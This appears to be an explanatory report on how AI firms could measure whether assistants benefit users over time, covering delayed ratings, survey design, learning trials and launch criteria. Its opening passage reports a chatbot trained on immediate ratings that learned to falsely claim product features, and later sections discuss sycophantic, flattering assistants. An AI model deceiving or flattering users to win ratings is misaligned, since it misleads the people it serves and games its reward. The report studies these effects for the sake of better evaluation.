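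When researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose while the customer's true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked, such as 8K resolution on a television.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Each person had to find a product with a particular feature. They asked the chatbot about it, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

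| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True benefit was scored as −1 for a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. More expensive suitable products scored between 0 and 1. The chatbots' first ratings differed by 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.28, so an A/B test that used those ratings would have found no clear difference between them. Their second ratings differed by more than a point.

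However, people learned the outcome in the same session, so they had no time to forget the conversation or to live with their choice and then defend it. The task also had a right answer that the researchers could reveal.

The same limit applies to the training method. Its main strength is that the chatbot's claims can't influence the simulated outcome, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes. This works well when a table lists each television's resolution. But if a user asks whether to confront her sister about money, the simulator has to predict how the sister will react. A simulator that was always too optimistic would train the chatbot to give bad advice, even without rewarding it for deception.

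### Two days and three weeks later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a real conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and asks again when they open an email on the same topic with similar wording. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed 40 of their trust ratings and lowered 32 of those. The average change was a fall of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. They also lowered 20 of the 23 accuracy ratings they changed.

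One participant, a realtor, had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to her colleagues. She lowered her rating after one of them told her the policy had been repealed. Another participant discussed a school project, then read several papers and raised his ratings for accuracy and relevance.

These numbers are weak evidence of a general decline. Of the five qualities, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and only barely (p = 0.045). Ratings from the same person also tend to be similar, so 71 pairs from eight people provide less evidence than 71 pairs from different people would. Ratings that start near the top of the scale have more room to fall than to rise. Finally, 69% of the conversations were about homework, where the stakes may have been low.

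*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial with a longer delay, run by the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later. In the advice group, 76% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, who had also received some suggestions. Even when the advice had high stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

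Right after the chat, the advice group's score on a combined measure of well-being was 0.09 points lower than the hobby group's, relative to each group's starting score. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.04. A company that measured well-being only on the day of the chat would therefore have preferred the hobby conversations, although their advantage was no longer clear at follow-up. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) had found that talking to a chatbot improved people's mood more than writing a journal did, but it left open whether the benefit lasts.

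The follow-up survey also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it scored about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was the same in the hobby group, so it doesn't prove that the advice worked. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change their lives, may say what they think the researchers want to hear, or may want to justify what they did. A delayed rating is therefore hard to interpret without a randomized comparison.

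The trial doesn't show that personal advice from a chatbot is useless, because the control group also talked to a chatbot, and well-being is a broad measure that could miss a better job application or a settled argument. The researchers also asked different questions right after the chat and at follow-up, so the results don't show how people's opinions of the same advice changed.

### What platforms learned from surveys

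Social media companies have much more experience with surveys, though they usually ask about something the user has just seen. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop Cunningham and colleagues describe used surveys about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Platforms send these single-item surveys to a random sample of users, which reduces the self-selection that affects thumbs ratings.

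Few people answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Still, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

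Several platforms said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was linked to long-term retention and that other models were not, depending on how the survey was worded and how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that using such surveys in ranking helps retention, but they know of no clear public evidence for this.

Broader questions seldom detect an effect. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Ranking changes typically move such measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Narrower questions detect effects more often. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general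 well-being didn't change.

Some platforms ask users about their last visit when they return. This simple form of delayed rating gives people time to reconsider, but it misses everyone who was unhappy enough not to come back.

### A survey for chatbot advice

Suppose a company is A/B testing two versions of an assistant and wants to know which gives better personal advice. It could use a model to pick out conversations in which the user asks what to do, then survey a random sample from each group. The model should use only the user's first message, because the two versions might steer later messages towards different topics.

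The company should schedule the survey when the user asks the question, perhaps two weeks ahead for a purchase and three months ahead for a job or a relationship. Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead waited for a related email, which reaches people at a relevant moment. But in an A/B test, a version that prompted more people to act would also trigger more surveys, so the two samples would no longer be comparable.

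The survey should go out by email so that it also reaches people who have stopped using the assistant. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 439 people answered a follow-up survey about a year after the first, and 108 of them had given up chatbots. A survey inside an app would have missed those 108. The email shouldn't mention the topic of the conversation, since someone else might see it.

The survey would first show the user her own question, to remind her what she had asked, and then the assistant's answer. Three questions would be enough:

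| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What did you do? | Followed the answer; followed part of it; did something else; haven't decided |
| Have you since found that anything in the answer was wrong? | Yes, and what; no; haven't checked |
| Knowing what you know now, would you want the same answer again? | Definitely; mostly; partly; no; too early to tell |

The first two questions ask about events, which are easier to report honestly than feelings. The last has several favourable options because people tend to choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" for the same reason. The company should also settle on the wording before the test because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, platforms can try different wordings until they find one that supports a change they already want to make.

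The company should survey each person only once, because repeated surveys can make participants unlike other users. One of Gebreegziabher and colleagues' participants said that repeated surveys had made her notice how often the chatbot agreed with her, and she began to trust its praise less.

An A/B test should compare the two versions after the same delay, instead of comparing early ratings with late ones. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more useful over successive sessions whether or not it was personalised to them. A company that saw its ratings rise could mistake users' growing familiarity for better answers.

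With about 1,000 replies per group, the survey could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly six percentage points or more, in the share of people who would definitely want the same answer. Luettgau and colleagues paid people £18 an hour for the follow-up. At that rate, a ten-minute survey costs £3 per reply, or £6,000 for both groups, which is cheap for a large AI company.

### People who don't reply

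Luettgau and colleagues recruited from a panel of paid survey takers, which helps explain their 95% response rate. Ordinary users would reply less often. In *Living with AI Companions*, 37% of the original participants answered the second survey.

Missing replies can make the worse version of a product look better. Suppose the company surveys 1,000 users of a frank version and 1,000 users of a flattering one. The advice works out for 600 people in the first group and 500 in the second. In each group, 40% of these satisfied users reply. Among disappointed users, 20% reply in the frank group but only 10% in the flattering group, where more of them have left in annoyance. The measured success rate is then 75% for the frank version (240 of 320 replies) and 80% for the flattering one (200 of 250 replies).

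The company could solve this by offering much more money to a random sample of the people who didn't reply. If nearly all of them answered, it would find that the advice had worked for about 53% of the silent users in the frank group and 40% in the flattering group. Weighting these answers to represent all the silent users would bring the totals back to 60% and 50%. A statistical correction based on what the company knows about the silent users is cheaper, but it depends on assumptions about why they didn't reply.

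### Mistakes that users never discover

Even after time has passed, users can't mark an answer down for an error they don't know about. The realtor would have kept her high opinion of ChatGPT's answer if her colleague had said nothing. The Claude users who had come to believe something false also continued to approve.

For factual claims, the company could check a sample of the answers and tell users about any errors before asking the last question. This would resemble the experiment by Liang and colleagues, but with real decisions instead of imaginary ones. Users would also benefit from the corrections.

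Personal advice is much harder to check. Luettgau and colleagues asked licensed professionals to grade how harmful pieces of advice were, and their agreement was poor, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the field. An expert panel could catch dangerous advice but would often disagree about whether someone should leave a job.

Luck also affects the ratings. Advice to apply for an excellent job that is hard to get may be sound even if most applicants fail, whereas advice to stay in a current job rarely leads to a visible failure. Random assignment gives both groups similar luck, but cautious advice still has this advantage. The company would need to read some of the answers to see whether the winning version was simply giving more cautious advice.

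These problems would get worse if the company used delayed ratings as a training reward. The model could then raise its score by giving advice that nobody can check, or by reassuring users later that a bad decision was wise.

### Do AI firms use delayed ratings?

No AI firm appears to have published a launch decision based on delayed ratings. In 2025 Liang and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, companies trained their advice chatbots on users' satisfaction with the conversation, not on what happened afterwards. They gave Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, as an example. OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could mean delayed ratings, but it hasn't defined the term.

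One likely obstacle is that a company would often replace a model before the results of a three-month survey arrived. A two-week survey about purchases or travel plans would usually avoid that. For slower decisions, a company could launch the new version based on early evidence, keep a small holdout group on the old one until the survey results arrive, and use those results to decide what to reward in the next model.

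*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers asked them how helpful the chatbot was and what they had done as a result of its advice. An AI company could use its own A/B tests to ask the same questions of users who had chosen to seek advice.

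## Do AI firms measure whether users learn or decide better?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say that their assistants should benefit the people who use them, and all three have run randomized trials of whether AI helps people learn. It isn't clear from their publications whether a bad result in such a trial could stop them from launching a model. This matters because a one-off trial covers only the version people used at the time, while a requirement to pass such a test before launch would apply to every new model. The firms may measure more than they publish.

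### What the firms say they want

OpenAI's post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful.

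People may also return less often because they have learned something. A student who asks ChatGPT to correct her Spanish emails four times a week may need it only once a week after she learns the grammar. OpenAI then loses three visits a week, even though she got what she wanted. A version that corrected the emails without explaining anything might keep her coming back four times a week.

The post also says that, after the April 2025 update, OpenAI was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It doesn't name the new measures.

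Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, lists benefiting users and the businesses that deploy Claude among its main priorities. In a post about people who turn to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wrote that it wants to avoid AIs exploiting users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue in ways that harm their wellbeing. A chatbot that pleads with people not to leave would clearly violate that aim, but the aim doesn't cover a coding assistant that gradually leaves engineers less able to find their own mistakes, because the assistant doesn't exploit anyone's emotions.

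Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* promises a rigorous scientific approach to AI's full effects on students' learning. Because this commits Google to measuring those effects, outsiders can check whether it keeps the promise.

### Practice scores and exam scores

Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether they have learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) summarizes a trial that did this in Turkish high schools (Bastani et al., 2025). About 1,000 students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version whose safeguards made it give hints instead of solutions, or with no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving version did 127% better on the practice problems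 and had no statistically detectable loss on the exam.

As a hypothetical example, if students without AI solved 30 out of 100 problems both in practice and in the exam, students with the ordinary chatbot would solve 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. Students with the hints would solve 68 in practice and, if the hints did no harm, 30 in the exam.

A company that compared the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, and looked only at practice scores, would have launched a product that lowered exam scores. Comparing the two chatbots on practice scores would have led it to choose the version with hints, which was also better for the exam. A company can therefore use a short-term metric to pick the better of two versions without learning that the other one does harm.

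### What the firms' own trials found

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published learning trials too. OpenAI reported its trial in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Google reported its trials in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by its LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi, and *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the same team and Fab AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an independent trial at Middlebury College in the United States. The table gives the results on questions that people answered without AI.

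| Trial | Run or funded by | Participants and comparison | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a code library, published January 2026 | Anthropic | 52 engineers, with or without an AI assistant | Quiz score of 50% after using AI, 67% after working without it |
| Studying for exams, published March 2026 | OpenAI | Over 300 college students, using ChatGPT's study mode or ordinary online resources | Microeconomics about 15% higher with study mode; no clear difference in neuroscience |
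| Maths tutoring in the UK, May–June 2025 | Google and Eedi | 165 students, with a supervised AI tutor, a human tutor or written hints | 66.2%, 60.7% and 56.2% correct on the next topic |
| Maths lessons in Sierra Leone, October–December 2025 | Google and Fab AI, with outside support | 1,763 students, in lessons with Gemini or ordinary lessons | 0.26 standard deviations higher with Gemini |
| Studying an unfamiliar topic, published 2026 | Middlebury College | 211 students, allowed or forbidden to use AI | 7.2 points higher with AI at once, 3.9 points higher a week later |

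Anthropic recruited mostly junior engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library. They had to build two features with Trio, and one group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. That group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. It also scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz, which means about a quarter fewer correct answers. Anthropic describes the scores as 17% lower, which understates the gap.

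The trial had only 52 participants, so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. Participants also took the quiz right after the task, so the trial didn't measure whether the gap lasted.

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. Their students had 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI, about 70% of whom did, scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 standard deviations higher a week later. The later gain is fairly uncertain, because a simple comparison with roughly 105 students per group has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations.

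The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic encouraged its engineers to work as quickly as possible, although the engineers knew a quiz would follow. The Middlebury students couldn't move on to another assignment by finishing early, and their pay depended partly on how well they did. People may use the same kind of assistant differently depending on whether they have a reason to learn or to finish.

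In both trials, people who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who had it do the work. The engineers who relied on it most scored below 40% on average, while those who asked about concepts scored 65% or more. At Middlebury, students who mainly had ChatGPT write for them got better marks for their first essay, but that advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without it. These comparisons don't prove that asking for explanations causes learning, because more motivated people may ask for more of them. Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot with or without hints.

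OpenAI's study mode is a set of instructions that make ChatGPT guide students through a problem and check their understanding. The trial compared two versions of it with resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. OpenAI reported scores for everyone it had offered study mode, including people who hardly used it, so the results don't reflect only the keenest students. But the trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether students learn more with study mode than with the default. OpenAI would need that comparison to choose between them.

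### Supervised tutors and classrooms

In Google's UK trial, human tutors read every message before a student saw it, and they sent about 76% of the AI's drafts with no or almost no changes. Google and Eedi measured whether students could answer the first question on the next topic. Students did so 5.5 percentage points more often after AI sessions than after human tutoring, but the uncertainty interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4. The same students switched between human and AI sessions, so the trial couldn't measure the cumulative effect of either.

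The tutors' edits show that a good teaching method can annoy students. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. A launch test based on thumbs-up ratings might well penalise those questions. Some of them may have been pointless, but neither ratings nor tutors' impressions can show which ones helped students learn.

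Students in Sierra Leone seem to have enjoyed learning with Gemini. Their teachers reported that classes rushed to the sessions and pressed for more time. The outside firm Oxford MeasurEd wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the trial (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

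Ghahramani describes the eight-week gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that a typical year's progress in comparable countries is only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. The confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

Stronger students benefited more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and 0.06 for a student who started one below. The trial tested Gemini as part of a way of teaching in which students worked in pairs and teachers planned the lessons and led discussions, so students using Gemini alone at home might learn much less.

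Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger trial with Google DeepMind, with 1,525 students at ten UK schools over 12 weeks. The main outcome is a standardised maths test, according to the trial's registration (Brazão, 2026, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*). One group's AI tutor has data on the student's past performance and mistakes, while another's doesn't. Comparing these groups is much closer to an ordinary A/B test of a product feature, except that the researchers will judge the result by what students learn.

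Two studies involve Microsoft or its products, but neither shows how the company decides whether to launch a model. A World Bank trial cited by Contractor and Reyes used Microsoft Copilot in teacher-led English classes in Nigeria. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described using AI for work they couldn't do before. Some said they had learned new skills, but the survey didn't test those skills, and the developers in METR's study had misjudged even their own speed.

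### Why usage records can't show learning

Fan argues that AI companies can see how people use their existing skills but not whether they are gaining new ones. For example, Anthropic has analysed more than four million conversations to find out which tasks people bring to Claude. If an engineer's code improves over six months, the company can't tell from those records whether she has become more skilled or Claude has improved.

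Records from one online learning platform, which Fan also discusses, suggest that unsupervised scores can be a misleading measure of learning. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. The platform didn't randomize access to ChatGPT, so something else could have contributed.

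### How to measure a decision

Researchers can measure how well people make decisions with an assistant's help, most simply by using questions with known answers. A company could give people medical test results that doctors have already interpreted, let them consult one of two models, and count how many choose the right next step with each model. However, people may take less care over a hypothetical patient than over their own health.

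Researchers can also measure calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong, so a lower score is better. Someone who always says she is 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. If she had said 70%, she would have scored 0.21 with the same answers. An assistant that flatters people could therefore worsen their calibration without changing their choices, by making them surer of themselves.

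A third possibility is to measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If people are always wrong when they reject correct advice, then:

share of correct decisions = a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − g) × u

Here a is the share of advice that is correct, f is how often users follow correct advice, and g is how often they follow wrong advice. Users who reject wrong advice find the right answer with probability u.

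Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that users who reject wrong advice decide correctly half the time, while those who reject correct advice always decide wrongly. A careful user who follows 95% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice makes 82% of her decisions correctly. A careless user who follows 84% of both makes only 69% of his decisions correctly. Both follow 84% of the advice overall, so a metric like the acceptance rate for code suggestions would be the same for both.

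A company shouldn't deliberately give users wrong advice to run such a test, but it could study the mistakes its model already makes. It could have experts check a sample of past answers, then ask users what they did with the wrong ones. It could also ask how the decisions turned out, using a delayed survey like the one Luettgau and colleagues ran on personal advice.

Some of the learning trials already contain parts of these measures. The quiz gap in Anthropic's trial was largest on debugging questions, which test whether an engineer can recognise faulty code, as she must before she can reject it. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have if they had been allowed to use it. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed about right, while the others overestimated how much it would have helped.

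Anthropic's disempowerment study comes fairly close to measuring how well real users decide, because it looked for signs that people had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But it could detect regret only if people mentioned it to Claude. It also didn't count decisions that turned out well, so it can't show how often the advice helped.

OpenAI wrote in an August 2025 post that when a user faces an important personal decision, such as whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help her weigh the arguments instead of giving an answer. This rule covers the model's behaviour, and it might or might not help people decide better. OpenAI could find out by randomly assigning some users to get this behaviour and others to get a direct recommendation, then asking both groups about their decisions three months later.

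### Which measures can stop a launch?

OpenAI promised in 2025 that the results of its behaviour tests, such as those for sycophancy, could block a launch. Anthropic reports how Claude does on evaluations of sycophancy and of conversations about suicide and self-harm. These tests all score what the model writes, not what people learn from it or do afterwards. They might not have revealed the problem with the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial, because a chatbot can give correct, polite and honest solutions that leave students worse at mathematics.

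OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, announced on 4 March 2026, could provide the missing evidence on whether users learn. OpenAI is developing it with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group. Models identify moments in a conversation when someone is learning, grade how well ChatGPT teaches, and track how each student's persistence and planning change over time. Students also take established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and schools can add exam scores.

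The tests and exam scores matter most, because a model that grades conversations could give high marks to answers that only look like good teaching. OpenAI plans to study the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. If a conversation's grade reliably predicted how well students later scored without help, the grades could serve as a surrogate for learning, at least until the next major change to the model.

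OpenAI describes the suite as a way to improve models based on learning outcomes, but it hasn't published a score that a model must reach before launch. To use the suite as a launch criterion, OpenAI would have to set a limit in advance, such as a fall of no more than 0.05 standard deviations on an unaided test a week later. If the new model were harmless, ruling out a larger fall with 80% power would take 6,400 students per group by the usual formula (16 / 0.05²). The Estonian study is large enough in principle, although OpenAI would need more students if it assigned models by classroom rather than by student.

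A test with a less demanding criterion would still detect large effects. About 35 people per group would be enough to detect a loss of 0.7 standard deviations, like the one among Anthropic's engineers. A company could run a test that small for every major model.

### The obstacles

At the start of the 2026 school year, OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* called research on AI and learning "early and mixed". In its March 2026 post, OpenAI also wrote that learning is hard to measure because schools differ in what they want students to learn, results from one setting may not apply in another, and a short study can miss effects that develop over time. These difficulties are real, but existing trials have managed some of them.

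Privacy is another concern, since linking someone's conversations to her exam results is more intrusive than counting her thumbs-ups. In Sierra Leone, Google obtained consent from parents and students and removed identifying details from 113,344 messages before analysing them. A company can also compare two groups' test scores without reading any conversations. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) ran the teaching platform in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* in compliance with the US law on student records. People who consent may differ from those who don't, but random assignment still gives a fair comparison among those who take part.

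ChatGPT and Gemini are hard to compare without an agreed standard, but to compare two versions of its own model, a company only has to give the users of each version the same test. Google paid an outside firm to write such a test, and the second Eedi trial uses an existing one. OpenAI is right to warn that one score could hide a trade-off, such as better recall but less persistence, which is a good reason to use several measures.

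People also use assistants for very different things, and a maths test doesn't measure whether Claude gives good advice about a lease. Google's LearnLM Team acknowledges that its UK results are limited evidence even for subjects such as history, where questions often have no single right answer. But a measure can be useful without covering every use. Contractor and Reyes cite research finding that college-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages and that more than a quarter of those relate to learning, so this group's learning accounts for roughly an eighth of all messages.

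The hardest obstacle is that outcomes take a long time to appear. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* reported in March 2026 that no longitudinal study had shown the real effects of generative AI on learning, and OpenAI expects some of its questions to take years to answer. A model may also change during a trial. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro about six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial, so the result applies to a mix of the two models.

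But some losses appear quickly. Fan describes a trial with 120 people in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes followed up after only a week, and Anthropic's whole session took about 75 minutes. A company that already tests each model on live users for a week could invite a few hundred of them to learn something new with the model, then quiz them without it.
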